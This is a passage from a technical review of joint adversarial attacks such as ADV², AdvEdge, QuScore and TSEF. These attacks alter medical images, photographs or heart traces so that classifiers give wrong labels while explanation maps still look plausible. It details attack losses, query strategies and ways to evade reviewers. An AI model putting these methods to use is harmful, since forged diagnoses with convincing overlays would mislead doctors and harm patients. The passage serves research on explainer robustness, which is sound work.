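ADV², which also controls the explanation map, fooled the classifier almost as often as plain PGD. PGD succeeded every time, and ADV² failed only against MASK, on about 20 of 1,000 photographs with ResNet and 40 of 1,000 with DenseNet. The classifier's average confidence in the wrong class was at least 0.98 throughout.

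The ADV² maps also overlapped much more with the clean maps than the PGD maps did. On ResNet, the average IoU rose from 0.21 after plain PGD to 0.65 after ADV² for MASK, and from 0.29 to 0.93 for RTS. On both classifiers, the average after ADV² was above 0.5 for all four explainers and above 0.9 for RTS.

If two highlighted regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.21 means that about 35% of one lies inside the other. At 0.65 the share is 79%, and at 0.93 it is 96%. By this measure, most of the area that MASK highlighted moved after plain PGD, while about a fifth moved after ADV².

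Zhang and colleagues also adapted ADV² to evade a filter that simplifies each input and checks whether the prediction changes. The filter then detected far fewer of the altered images.

### The skin cancer classifier

The medical test used the skin lesion classifier that came second in the 2018 challenge. ADV² kept the average IoU with the clean map above 0.62 for every explainer. The average difference per pixel fell from 0.25 with plain PGD to 0.06 with ADV² for CAM, 0.23 to 0.08 for MASK, 0.19 to 0.06 for gradient saliency and 0.15 to 0.02 for RTS.

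Plain PGD changed the CAM maps slightly more here than it did with ResNet on ImageNet, and the gradient maps almost twice as much. An ordinary attack therefore left traces in the dermatologist's overlay, even though an overlay on the lesion could suit either diagnosis. ADV² removed most of those traces.

The test on skin photographs is less thorough than the one on ImageNet and gives only limited evidence about hospitals. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many photographs they altered or how many of those received the target label. They call the forged maps visually indiscernible from the clean ones, but this was their own judgement of sample images, and no dermatologist took part. The attacker also knew every parameter of the classifier and the explainer, and could edit the digital file before the classifier received it.

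### Other ways to build a joint attack

The joint loss also works with attacks other than PGD. Zhang and colleagues combined it with one that shifts pixels slightly sideways instead of changing their colours. The maps were again much closer to the clean ones than without the explanation loss, although MASK resisted this version better than the other explainers.

Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2022) reused the joint loss in *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted*, but concentrated the noise along edges. Their attack, AdvEdge, multiplies each pixel's step by the strength of the edge at that point, so most of the noise falls along outlines, where it is harder to see. A stricter version changes only pixels on clear edges. Against the same four explainers, both attacks caused wrong labels as often as ADV² did, with less noise and with maps closer to the clean ones. A white-box attacker can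 therefore do better than ADV². The same group has since attacked vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, in *Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025). *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) applies the idea to data such as heart recordings.

*Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) implements the patch attack mentioned earlier. The attacker pastes a small square into the corner of a photograph and optimises its contents to change the label. An added loss term penalises any importance in that corner of the Grad-CAM map.

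Unlike ADV², this set-up has a known right answer. ADV² spreads its changes over the whole image, so nobody can be certain which region a faithful map of the altered image should highlight. The patch leaves the rest of the image untouched, so it must be the cause of the wrong label. If Grad-CAM doesn't highlight the patch, its map is wrong as an explanation and also useful to the attacker.

### How convincing are the forged maps?

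Zhang and colleagues took their threshold for a plausible map, an IoU of 0.5, from object detection, where researchers use it to decide whether a program has drawn a box in roughly the right place. Two regions of equal size reach 0.5 when they share two thirds of their area. In a skin photograph, the remaining third of the highlight could lie on healthy skin or on a hair, which a dermatologist might find odd. The score also depends on the method for turning a map into a region. RTS maps are already almost black and white, but for the others Zhang and colleagues had to choose a cut-off above which a pixel counts as highlighted.

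The test is also too strict in one way, because it requires the forged map to resemble a clean map that the dermatologist never sees. A forged map that covers a different part of the lesion might score 0.3 and still satisfy her. Similarity to the clean map stands in for plausibility because the clean map presumably looks normal, but a low score doesn't prove that a reviewer would object.

The hospital can't use these results to determine $s$, the share of convincing maps in the earlier inequality for when an explainer does net harm. The success rates count wrong labels regardless of how the map looks, and the IoU scores are averages over many images. An average of 0.65 could mean that every photograph scored about 0.65, or that 70% scored 0.9 and the rest below 0.1. In the second case, nearly a third of the altered photographs would come with a suspicious map.

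Gradient saliency was the hardest of the four explainers to control. It had the lowest IoU scores, and ADV² showed the least improvement over plain PGD on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker has to use the gradient to change the label and cannot easily keep it intact for the map. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) also reports that gradient maps are difficult to forge.

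A gradient map can be hard to forge exactly and still give a reviewer little useful information, so difficulty of forgery alone doesn't justify a hospital's switching to gradient maps. Even plain PGD, which isn't designed to preserve the explanation, changed them less than half as much as it changed any other type of map. Fong and Vedaldi had already observed that these maps are diffuse and respond strongly in places where a person sees nothing relevant. IoU also heavily penalizes small shifts in scattered dots. If every dot moved one pixel to the left, the overlap could fall close to zero while the overlay looked the same to a person.

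None of the ADV² experiments involved human reviewers, so they did not test whether the forged maps would lead doctors to accept more wrong labels.

### Does the attack leave traces in the maps for other classes?

Checking the maps for two classes may reveal an attack that a single map would miss. An explainer can draw a map for any class, including those the classifier did not choose. In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that hiding an attack seems easy only because earlier studies compared maps for one class at a time. They prove that an attack cannot leave the maps for both the true class $y$ and the target class $y'$ unchanged.

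The proof applies to explainers whose map entries add up to the class score, as they do for CAM up to a constant factor. Write $I(x, c)$ for the map for class $c$ and $f_c(x)$ for the score. If the score changes by some amount, the entries of the map must change by at least that amount in total. An attack on the clean image $x$ that produces $x'$ therefore satisfies

$$\lVert I(x, y) - I(x', y) \rVert_1 + \lVert I(x, y') - I(x', y') \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \big(f_y(x) - f_y(x')\big) + \big(f_{y'}(x') - f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

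The attack has succeeded, so $f_{y'}(x')$ is at least as large as $f_y(x')$, and the right-hand side is at least $f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)$, the margin by which the true class $y$ originally outscored $y'$. For example, if "melanoma" scores 9 and "mole" scores 3 on the clean photograph, the changes in the two maps must add up to at least 6. A larger perturbation budget doesn't lower this minimum, because the bound depends only on the clean image.

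Boopathy and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a monkey that the attacker wants the classifier to label as a fish. They searched for successful attacks that changed the class activation maps (CAMs) as little as possible. When they penalised only changes in the "monkey" map, the attack kept that map nearly intact but changed the "fish" map more than plain PGD did. When they penalised changes in both maps, the total change stayed high and hardly fell even when the attack was allowed to alter the image more. They conclude that checking one class gives "a false sense of ease", and they use the two-class measure to train more robust classifiers.

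The theorem is consistent with the ADV² results. In the clinic, the overlay explains the label the classifier gives, so the attacker needs the "mole" map of the altered photograph to look like the "melanoma" map of the clean one. The theorem allows this because it compares each class's map only with the same class's map from before the attack. It also concerns total amounts, which the overlay may not show. If an attack doubles every value in the "mole" map and the software rescales each overlay to the same range of colours, the doctor sees no difference.

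Showing the dermatologist the maps for both diagnoses would give her more to inspect, and might expose an attacker who had prepared only one map. But she could not calculate the change that the theorem guarantees, because she would also need the maps of the clean photograph. A hospital that still had the clean photograph could find the tampering without an explainer by comparing the two files directly.

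## Does the joint attack work on other data and with less knowledge of the system?

ADV² works on photographs when the attacker knows every parameter of the classifier and the explainer. Later researchers changed the data, the design of the classifier and how much the attacker knows.

### Heart traces and other time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a heart trace (ECG). An explainer scores each moment of the recording, and a cardiologist can check whether the highest-scoring stretch makes medical sense. For left and right bundle branch block, two common faults in the heart's electrical conduction, the highest scores should fall on the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each beat.

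In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (ICML 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues attack a transformer classifier paired with three explainers. Two of them, TIMEX and TIMEX++, are designed for time series and favour smooth, connected highlights. The third is integrated gradients. One of the four main benchmarks consists of 92,511 labelled heartbeats from 47 people, with 360 measurements per beat. The other three are synthetic datasets whose designers hid a pattern in noise, so the stretch that determines the class is known exactly.

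The attacker picks a wrong class at random and wants the explainer to highlight the stretch of signal that determines the true class. A successful attack on a heart trace therefore produces a wrong diagnosis while the explainer highlights the QRS complex. The attacker may change each measurement by at most 10% of the signal's range, which is about three times the limit used for ADV² on photographs, relative to scale.

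Wang and colleagues measure the match between the explanation and the target stretch by the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every moment inside the stretch scores higher than every moment outside it. For random scores, it is roughly the stretch's share of the signal. The table shows the results for TIMEX++, first the share of inputs that received the target label and then the match. TSEF is the new attack.

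| Benchmark | Random noise | PGD | ADV² | TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | 1.4% / 0.786 | 84.6% / 0.258 | 79.5% / 0.617 | 84.8% / 0.845 |
| SeqComb-UV (synthetic) | 2.7% / 0.471 | 50.2% / 0.465 | 46.8% / 0.533 | 56.8% / 0.577 |
| SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | 9.0% / 0.452 | 74.5% / 0.484 | 73.5% / 0.630 | 78.9% / 0.661 |
| Heart traces | 9.3% / 0.636 | 94.6% / 0.639 | 93.5% / 0.705 | 95.1% / 0.713 |

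TSEF beat ADV² on both measures on every benchmark, but its lead on the match measure ranged from 0.228 on LowVar to only 0.008 on the heart traces.

The first column shows how good the explanations are when the label rarely changes. On the heart traces, explanations under plain PGD matched the QRS complex as well as those under random noise, and the same was true for the other two explainers. A cardiologist who checked only whether the highlight fell on the QRS complex would have no more reason to suspect the PGD traces than the noisy ones. Wang and colleagues treat a shifted explanation as the warning sign that TSEF removes. By this measure, plain PGD gave a clear warning on only one benchmark, LowVar.

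A stricter auditor would compare the explanations from before and after the attack. In two further tests, the attacks therefore tried to reproduce the top 10% of features in the clean explanation. On recordings from wearable motion sensors, with TIMEX++, the match was 0.696 for PGD, 0.820 for ADV² and 0.876 for TSEF, and each attack produced the target label about 60% of the time. On brain recordings, where the attacker wanted a seizure to pass as normal activity, TSEF reached a match of 0.912 but changed the label in only 20% of cases. PGD and ADV² changed it in 19%, so the main obstacle was changing the label, not forging the explanation.

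### Why changes everywhere scatter the explanation

Wang and colleagues designed TSEF around a theorem about attacks that change the whole signal a little. Let the signal $X$ have $d$ measurements, and let $\Omega$ be the short stretch that the explanation ought to highlight. The attacker takes a single PGD step that lowers the prediction loss and ignores the explainer, so every measurement moves up or down by $\varepsilon$. If $A_i(\tilde{X})$ is the attribution of measurement $i$ after this step, then under certain assumptions

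$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \notin \Omega} |A_i(\tilde{X})|\Big] \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon\,(d - |\Omega|).$$

The left-hand side is the expected total attribution outside the proper stretch. Its lower bound grows with the number of measurements outside that stretch, so a long signal gets a lot of attribution in the wrong places.

The proof considers one outside measurement at a time. To a first approximation, the step changes the measurement's attribution by $\varepsilon$ times the slope of the attribution in the direction of the attack. The theorem assumes that the average size of this slope is at least $\gamma$ for at least a fraction $\eta$ of the outside measurements. Two things could cancel part of the change. One is the measurement's original attribution, which is on average at most $\beta_0$, and the other is the curvature of the attribution function, which contributes at most $L\varepsilon^2/2$.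 If $\varepsilon$ lies between $4\beta_0/\gamma$ and $\gamma/2L$, each is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/4$, which leaves at least $\gamma\varepsilon/2$ for each measurement in that fraction. Adding these up gives the bound, with $c = \eta\gamma/2$.

For example, suppose a heartbeat has 360 measurements, 40 of them in the proper stretch, and half of the other 320 respond to the attack. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each of these 160 measurements has an expected attribution of at least 0.02 after the attack, for a total of at least 3.2. If the recording were twice as long and the proper stretch still had 40 measurements, the total would be at least 6.8.

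The assumption that many outside measurements respond already contains much of the conclusion. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the slope would vanish only if many separate effects cancelled exactly. The theorem also covers only one step by an attacker who ignores the explainer, so it does not prove that ADV² must fail. It does suggest why ADV² might struggle on long signals, because the prediction loss changes every measurement and the explanation loss has to undo the side effects nearly everywhere.

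TSEF therefore restricts where the signal changes. It first looks for the parts of the signal whose removal would most help produce both the wrong label and the desired explanation, with penalties that favour few, connected stretches. It then splits the selected part into its component frequencies and strengthens or weakens each one, scaling the result to stay within the budget. This changes trends and rhythms only in the selected part. The attack repeats both stages 100 times.

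Tests with one stage removed only partially support the theorem. On SeqComb-MV, an attack that used PGD within the selected stretches got a match of 0.632, about the same as ADV², and produced the target label less often. On LowVar, an attack that altered frequencies across the whole signal reached 0.796, far above ADV²'s 0.617, so changing frequencies helped even when the attacker did not concentrate the changes in time.

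ADV² also ran for fewer steps. TSEF takes 10 steps in the first stage and 20 in the second in each round, or 3,000 over 100 rounds, while Wang and colleagues ran ADV² for at most 300. More steps might have closed some of the gap. The gap also depends on the classifier. With TimesFM 2.5, a large pretrained time-series model, the match on LowVar was 0.776 for ADV² and 0.795 for TSEF.

### Keeping the noise on the edges of objects

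AdvEdge and its stricter version, AdvEdge+, also confine the noise to outlines in the image. Abdukhamidov and colleagues find the outlines with a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. AdvEdge+ leaves any pixel with an edge strength of 0.1 or less unchanged. The researchers compared both attacks with ADV² on 1,000 photographs, using ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169.

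When built on PGD, all three attacks changed the label every time, but the maps improved only slightly. On ResNet, the average difference from the clean map was 0.081 with ADV² and 0.074 with AdvEdge+ for gradient saliency, 0.063 and 0.062 for CAM, and 0.545 and 0.482 for MASK. Even the lower MASK figure is far above the 0.09 that Zhang and colleagues reported for ADV². Either the two groups scaled the maps differently or the attack worked much less well in the later study.

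The classifier was also less confident in the wrong labels than in the original ADV² experiments, where its average confidence was at least 0.98. With CAM on ResNet, the average was about 0.55 for all three attacks, perhaps because they ran for only 300 steps. A dermatologist who sees a mole labeled harmless with 55% confidence has a reason to check it again, even if the map looks convincing.

The attacks had trouble with photographs whose clean map was scattered across the image. They also failed on some photographs that the classifier had barely classified correctly, because a small change could move the highlight to a different object. Computing time was not a major obstacle, since one altered image took about 16 seconds for CAM on ResNet and about three minutes for MASK.

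Abdukhamidov and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker knows the classifier but targets the wrong explainer. On ResNet, the CAM map differed from the clean one by 0.06 when the attack targeted CAM, and by 0.23 to 0.28 when it targeted one of the other three explainers. The latter differences are at least as large as the 0.22 that Zhang and colleagues measured after plain PGD. A hospital that kept its explanation method secret could therefore make it harder for an attacker to produce a map that closely matches the clean one. But Abdukhamidov and colleagues observed that the highlight usually stayed on the object even when the map differed from the clean one, so a reviewer who has never seen the clean map might still accept it.

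### Attackers who cannot see the parameters

Wang and colleagues used two separately trained classifiers on LowVar to test whether signals prepared on a substitute system also fool the real one. The wrong label carried over much better than the forged explanation. Signals prepared against the system with TIMEX++ gave the target label 67% of the time on the system with TIMEX, but the explanation match was only 0.361, compared with 0.751 for a direct attack. In the other direction, the match was 0.422, compared with 0.845 for a direct attack.

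A black-box attacker can also query the real system. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, presented the first joint attack for the decision-based setting. The attacker in this setting sees only the classifier's chosen label, not its probabilities, but can still aim for a particular wrong class. Zhan and colleagues report high success rates and high IoU scores for every combination of classifier and explainer they tested.

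QuScore, the attack in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023), needs the real classifier's output probabilities and aims for any wrong class. The attacker first runs AdvEdge on a substitute classifier and its explainer to make five altered versions of a photograph, then submits them to the real classifier. If none of them changes the label, the attacker runs a genetic algorithm on them. It picks two of the five at random and finds which one lowered the real classifier's confidence in the true class more. It combines them into a new version that takes about 70% of its noise from the better one, with a few random changes. The new version replaces the worse one, and the process repeats until the label changes or the attacker has used 50,000 queries.

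On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, QuScore succeeded 95% of the time against the classifier Inception-V3, averaging 363 to 480 queries depending on the substitute and the explainer. Against DenseNet, ResNet and VGG, it succeeded at least 99% of the time, averaging 158 to 232 queries. On the smaller images from the CIFAR collections, it always succeeded, averaging 53 to 170 queries.

The median was five queries in every test, just enough to try the five starting images, so the attacker didn't need the genetic algorithm for at least half of the photographs. A few difficult photographs account for the high averages. A hospital would be unlikely to notice someone uploading five nearly identical pictures of one mole, though it might notice hundreds.

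The attacker still needs a substitute classifier trained on the same task. This was easy in these experiments because the substitute and the target were trained on the same public image collections. Someone attacking the skin clinic would need a skin classifier comparable to the clinic's. The attacker also needs to know, or guess, the target's explanation method. QuScore requires no access to the clinic's explainer, but the tests used the same method, CAM or gradient saliency, on both the substitute and the target.

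The reported success rates measure only wrong labels, not whether the explanation was preserved. The genetic algorithm never checks the real system's map. It starts with images that preserve the map on the substitute and relies on this property carrying over. The researchers report a median IoU with the clean maps above 0.8, though the scores varied more for CAM on Inception-V3 and VGG. They did not report map similarity for an ordinary black-box attack that ignores the explainer, so the benefit of starting with AdvEdge is unknown.

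*Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) is a shorter paper on the same method that covers only CAM. Its success rates, 99% on DenseNet with about 210 queries and 100% on ResNet with about 189, are identical to figures in the longer study, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence.

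### Vision transformers, text and graphs

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them in a series of blocks. Normally only the last block feeds the layer that chooses the class. AdViT, an attack by Abdukhamidov and colleagues, applies that layer to the output of every block, which gives the attacker a gradient from each one. In tests on nine transformers with two explainers, AdViT changed the label every time, both with full access and in a black-box version that uses a genetic algorithm. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label reached 98% with full access but no more than 76% without it.

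One of the two explainers, IA-RED², is unusual in that its explanation partly determines the classifier's prediction. It scores each patch and excludes those below a threshold, such as 0.5, from the later blocks. AdViT succeeded here as well, although this link might be expected to make the explanation and the prediction harder to manipulate separately.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues also report successful attacks on four transformers available online through programming interfaces. This is the closest any of these studies came to a deployed system. It shows that the attack can work on a classifier that someone else is running, but the four models were general image classifiers. Nobody was using their maps to diagnose patients or approve transactions, and no reviewer had a chance to reject the altered images.

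Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Fan and colleagues attacked a graph classifier and its explanations together. Graph classifiers work on networks such as molecules or social connections. Wang and colleagues also cite a text attack by Ivankay and colleagues that replaces words without changing the text's meaning. This attack preserves the classifier's prediction, so it is not evidence that a joint attack on text would work.

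### Do some explainers resist?

No explainer resisted the attacks consistently, and the ranking depends on how researchers measure similarity between maps. Gradient saliency had the lowest IoU scores of the four explainers in the ADV² experiments, but in the QuScore experiments its scores were closer to 1 than CAM's. The ADV² experiments used a single cut-off to turn each map into a highlighted region, while the QuScore experiments averaged the IoU over nine cut-offs, starting at 0.1. A low cut-off can produce a high IoU even if the brightest spots in two maps are in different places. If 90% of the pixels in each map are above the cut-off, the two regions share at least 80% of the image, so their IoU is at least 0.8.

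On the heart traces, ADV² achieved a match of only 0.276 against integrated gradients, but this low score is no sign that the explainer withstood manipulation. Random noise, which rarely changed the label, gave just 0.197, and the explainer was already poor at finding the QRS complex.

MASK took the longest to attack, and in the AdvEdge experiments its maps for attacked images differed most from those for clean images, which suggests that it is more resistant. This may be partly because it runs a slow search for every image, which also slows down the hospital using it. Wang and colleagues note that their method needs gradients from the explainer, so it does not directly apply to explainers such as LIME.

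Most of the image experiments used 1,000 photographs per collection, enough to measure a success rate to within a few percentage points. There is less independent replication, since AdvEdge, QuScore and AdViT all come from overlapping teams led by Abdukhamidov. Each black-box attack by this group also starts from images prepared on a substitute model. Among the image studies here, only Zhan and colleagues provide independent evidence that a joint attack can work without access to the model's parameters.

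## Why can a prediction and its explanation be moved apart?

A prediction and its explanation can change separately because they depend on different properties of the same function. Suppose a classifier has two input features, $a$ and $b$, and computes the score $2a - b$. It chooses the positive class when the score is above zero and the negative class otherwise. At $(0.4, 1.0)$ the score is $-0.2$, so the classifier chooses the negative class. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 moves the input to $(0.5, 0.9)$, which raises the score to $0.1$ and changes the prediction to the positive class.

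The gradient saliency map is $(2, 1)$ before and after the attack, so a reviewer who compared the two maps would see no difference. The map is the same for every input because a linear function has the same slope everywhere.

Another common explainer, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value. The map is $(0.8, -1.0)$ before the attack and $(1.0, -0.9)$ afterwards. Its entries rise by 0.2 and 0.1, and the score rises by their total, 0.3. The entries of this map add up to the score, so the score cannot change unless at least one entry does.

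The second explainer reacts to the attack, but its map depends on how the data are encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Gradient saliency gave the same maps for both networks, while gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave different maps. In the example, we can subtract 1 from each feature and add 1 to the score to compensate. The input $(0.4, 1.0)$ becomes $(-0.6, 0)$ and the score is still $-0.2$, but the map changes from $(0.8, -1.0)$ to $(-1.2, 0)$. Feature $b$'s entry, which was the largest in magnitude, is now zero. The attack still changes the map by 0.3 in total.

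### The prediction-interpretation gap

Zhang and colleagues propose that a root cause of ADV²'s success is the prediction-interpretation gap, their term for an explanation's partial independence from the prediction it is supposed to explain. The attack aims to both change the label and control the map. These aims seem to conflict, and an attacker should have trouble achieving both if the map fully described how the classifier reached its label.

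To test this, they picked a random wrong class and a random target map for each photograph. The map was a rectangle or circle of ones at a random position and angle, with zeros elsewhere, so it was unrelated to the photograph or the class. On ResNet, ADV² produced the wrong label for 99% of photographs with MASK and 100% with the other three explainers. The table shows the average per-pixel distance from the resulting maps to the clean maps and to the random targets.

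| Explainer | Distance from clean map | Distance from target map |
|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| MASK | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The evidence is strong for CAM and RTS and weak for gradient saliency. A CAM map that ends up 0.50 from the clean map and 0.04 from the target must have started at least 0.46 from the target, so the attack removed most of that distance. For gradient saliency, the same subtraction gives a minimum starting distance of only 0.06, so these averages don't rule out that the clean maps were already closer to the targets than the attacked maps were.

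In a second test, the target map came from a clean photograph whose class was neither the original image's class nor the attacker's target class. The classifier might label an image as a teapot while the explainer produced the map for a photograph of a dog. The attack changed the label every time, and the maps it produced closely resembled the target maps.

These experiments show that an attacker can choose the label and the map separately, but not that the maps are wrong. The attack might place the evidence for the wrong class inside the random patch, in which case a map highlighting the patch would be accurate. Even an accurate CAM map has only 49 values, while the photograph has 150,528, so an attacker can change the photograph in many ways that produce the same map.

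Zhang and colleagues' third experiment better shows what the explainers miss. They took images they had built to fool one explainer and computed the other three explainers' maps of them. Each row of the table shows how far one explainer's map was from its clean map, first after plain PGD and then after attacks aimed at each of the four explainers.

| Map measured | Plain PGD | Aimed at GRAD | Aimed at CAM | Aimed at MASK | Aimed at RTS |
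|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

An image that preserved one explainer's map usually changed the other explainers' maps about as much as plain PGD did. The RTS maps were an exception in two cases. Images built against CAM changed them less than PGD did (0.13 compared with 0.22), and images built against MASK changed them more (0.74).

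Zhang and colleagues suggest that each explainer captures only one aspect of the classifier. MASK, for example, doesn't measure what happens inside the network, while CAM doesn't measure how the prediction responds to changes in the input. An attacker has to control only the aspect that the hospital's explainer measures.

The poor transfer fits this account, but it doesn't prove that no image can preserve all four maps. Each attack had only one explainer in its loss, so the search didn't constrain the other maps. Zhang and colleagues expect that an attacker could include several explainers in the loss.

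Gradient maps also depend on details that have no effect on any prediction. A network usually computes a raw score for each class and converts these scores into probabilities with softmax, which depends only on the differences between them. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every raw score therefore changes no probability. For example, suppose an input has features $a$ and $b$, and two classes have the scores $a$ and 0. The gradient map for the first class is $(1, 0)$. Adding $5b$ to both scores leaves every probability the same, but the map becomes $(1, 5)$ and $b$ looks five times as important as $a$. Gradients of the probabilities or of the loss don't have this problem.

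### Does completeness tie the explanation to the prediction?

Integrated gradients should be harder to separate from the prediction, because completeness ties the sum of its attributions to the output. Zhang and colleagues state this as a limit on the attacker in their Proposition 1.

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of the positive class. The attacker changes a negative input $x_\circ$ into $x_*$ to raise this probability. Define

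$$\Delta m[i] = (x_*[i] - x_\circ[i]) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_\circ + t(x_* - x_\circ))}{\partial x[i]}\, dt,$$

which is the integrated-gradients map of $x_*$ with the clean input as the baseline. Proposition 1 states that

$$f(x_*) - f(x_\circ) \le \lVert \Delta m \rVert_1 .$$

The proof uses the straight line from the clean input to the attacked one. By the chain rule, $f$ changes along this line at the rate $\sum_i (x_*[i] - x_\circ[i])\, \partial f/\partial x[i]$. Integrating from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ gives $f(x_*) - f(x_\circ) = \sum_i \Delta m[i]$. A sum can't be larger than the sum of its absolute values, so the inequality holds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker's goals of a confident wrong label and an unchanged map fundamentally conflict.

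However, $\Delta m$ is not the change a reviewer would see. A hospital would normally use a neutral baseline $\bar{x}$, such as a black image, for both photographs, and the visible change is the difference between the maps $m_\circ$ and $m_*$ computed with that baseline. Zhang and colleagues substitute $\Delta m$ because this difference is hard to calculate directly. Completeness makes the substitution unnecessary. The entries of $m_*$ add up to $f(x_*) - f(\bar{x})$ and those of $m_\circ$ to $f(x_\circ) - f(\bar{x})$. Subtracting one sum from the other removes the baseline, so

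$$\lVert m_* - m_\circ \rVert_1 \ge |f(x_*) - f(x_\circ)| .$$

When the score is linear and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients equals gradient times input. The opening example changes the map by exactly this minimum, 0.3.

The minimum change to the map may be too small to see. A probability can rise by at most 1, and a map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 entries, so an average change of about 0.00002 per pixel is enough. If half the entries in the clean map are 0.001 and half are −0.001, their absolute values add up to about 50, and a total change of 1 is 2% of that sum.

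Boopathy and colleagues tested this in practice by searching for successful attacks on small CIFAR-10 photographs that changed the integrated-gradients maps for the true and target classes as little as possible. They measured each entry's change as a share of the clean map's range from lowest to highest value, and these shares added up to an average of 4.98 per map. CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels, so the map's value at each pixel changed on average by less than half a percent of the range.

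The inequality also applies only when both maps explain the same output, but the dermatologist's overlay always explains the current label. Sundararajan and colleagues note that most networks have a baseline where the prediction is near zero. If the classifier gives the current label a probability of 0.99 in both cases, and both classes are near zero at the baseline, then each map's entries add up to about 0.99, and completeness allows the two overlays to be identical.

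Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to other gradient-based explainers, including plain gradient saliency, because these methods are closely related. The opening example contradicts this, since the class flips but the saliency map doesn't change. Using probabilities instead of raw scores makes no difference to the overlay, because with two classes the slopes of the two probabilities differ only in sign, which saliency ignores. Gradient saliency had the lowest IoU scores in the ADV² experiments, but Proposition 1 can't be the reason.

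### Moving the explanation alone

An attacker can also change the map without changing the prediction. Suppose the output is the larger of two features, $f(a, b) = \max(a, b)$, which a ReLU network can compute as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. At $(0.51, 0.50)$, the output is 0.51 and the gradient map is $(1, 0)$. Moving each feature by 0.01 to $(0.50, 0.51)$ leaves the output at 0.51 but changes the map to $(0, 1)$, which shifts all the importance from the first feature to the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the output of a ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so the gradient map is constant within a region and jumps at its border.

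Integrated gradients with a zero baseline jumps as well, from $(0.51, 0)$ to $(0, 0.51)$. Both maps add up to 0.51, as completeness requires. Completeness therefore gives no protection here, because the attacker moves the attribution to other features without changing the total.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that the same thing happens with real networks. They altered images within the perturbation budget to change the map while keeping the label. One version of the attack lowered the importance of the $k$ most important pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third drew importance into a chosen region. Each ran for 300 steps and, from the images that kept the original label, selected the one whose map had changed most. Like Zhang and colleagues, they replaced the ReLU with a smooth curve to calculate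 the steps, then tested the images on the original network.

In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it. On 512 ImageNet photographs, the first two attacks changed the maps far more than random noise did, without significantly changing the classifier's confidence. Integrated gradients was harder to attack than the other two explainers, gradient saliency and a related method called DeepLIFT.

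Random noise was also surprisingly effective by one measure. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the map's overall shape hardly changed, so a reviewer might not have noticed. The researchers found that how far the map's centre of mass moved better matched their own impression of visible change, and random noise moved it only a little.

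Attacks can also change explanations based on training examples. Influence functions estimate which training images contributed most to a prediction. In one example, a classifier that tells roses from sunflowers labeled an altered sunflower image "sunflower" with even more confidence than the original, but the training images rated most influential were now pink and red roses. On average, only two of the five most influential images were still in the top five after an attack.

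Ghorbani and colleagues trace this fragility partly to the large number of input features. They consider a score $q(w^\top x)$, where $q$ is a curved function. A small change $\delta$ in the input changes every feature's importance by the same proportion, roughly

$$\frac{q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)}\, w^\top \delta .$$

If the attacker moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top \delta$ equals $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. With $d$ weights of size $1/\sqrt{d}$, this is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet one. The attacks worked less well on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with its smaller factor. But in this simple model all the map's entries grow or shrink together, so the map looks the same once the software rescales it.

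A network needs at least two hidden units before importance can move from one feature to another. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a two-layer network whose units respond to perpendicular directions in the input. The gradient map changes fastest along the direction of a single unit, while the score changes fastest along a combination of all of them. If 100 units contribute equally to the slope, the angle between these two directions is about 84 degrees. A small step along the first direction then changes the score only a tenth as much as an equal step along the second. An attacker can therefore change the map with little effect on the prediction.

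Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the explainer produce a map of their choice. In the notation used for ADV², with $f(x)$ now standing for the full list of outputs, they minimised

$$\lVert g(x; f) - m_t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert f(x) - f(x_\circ) \rVert^2 .$$

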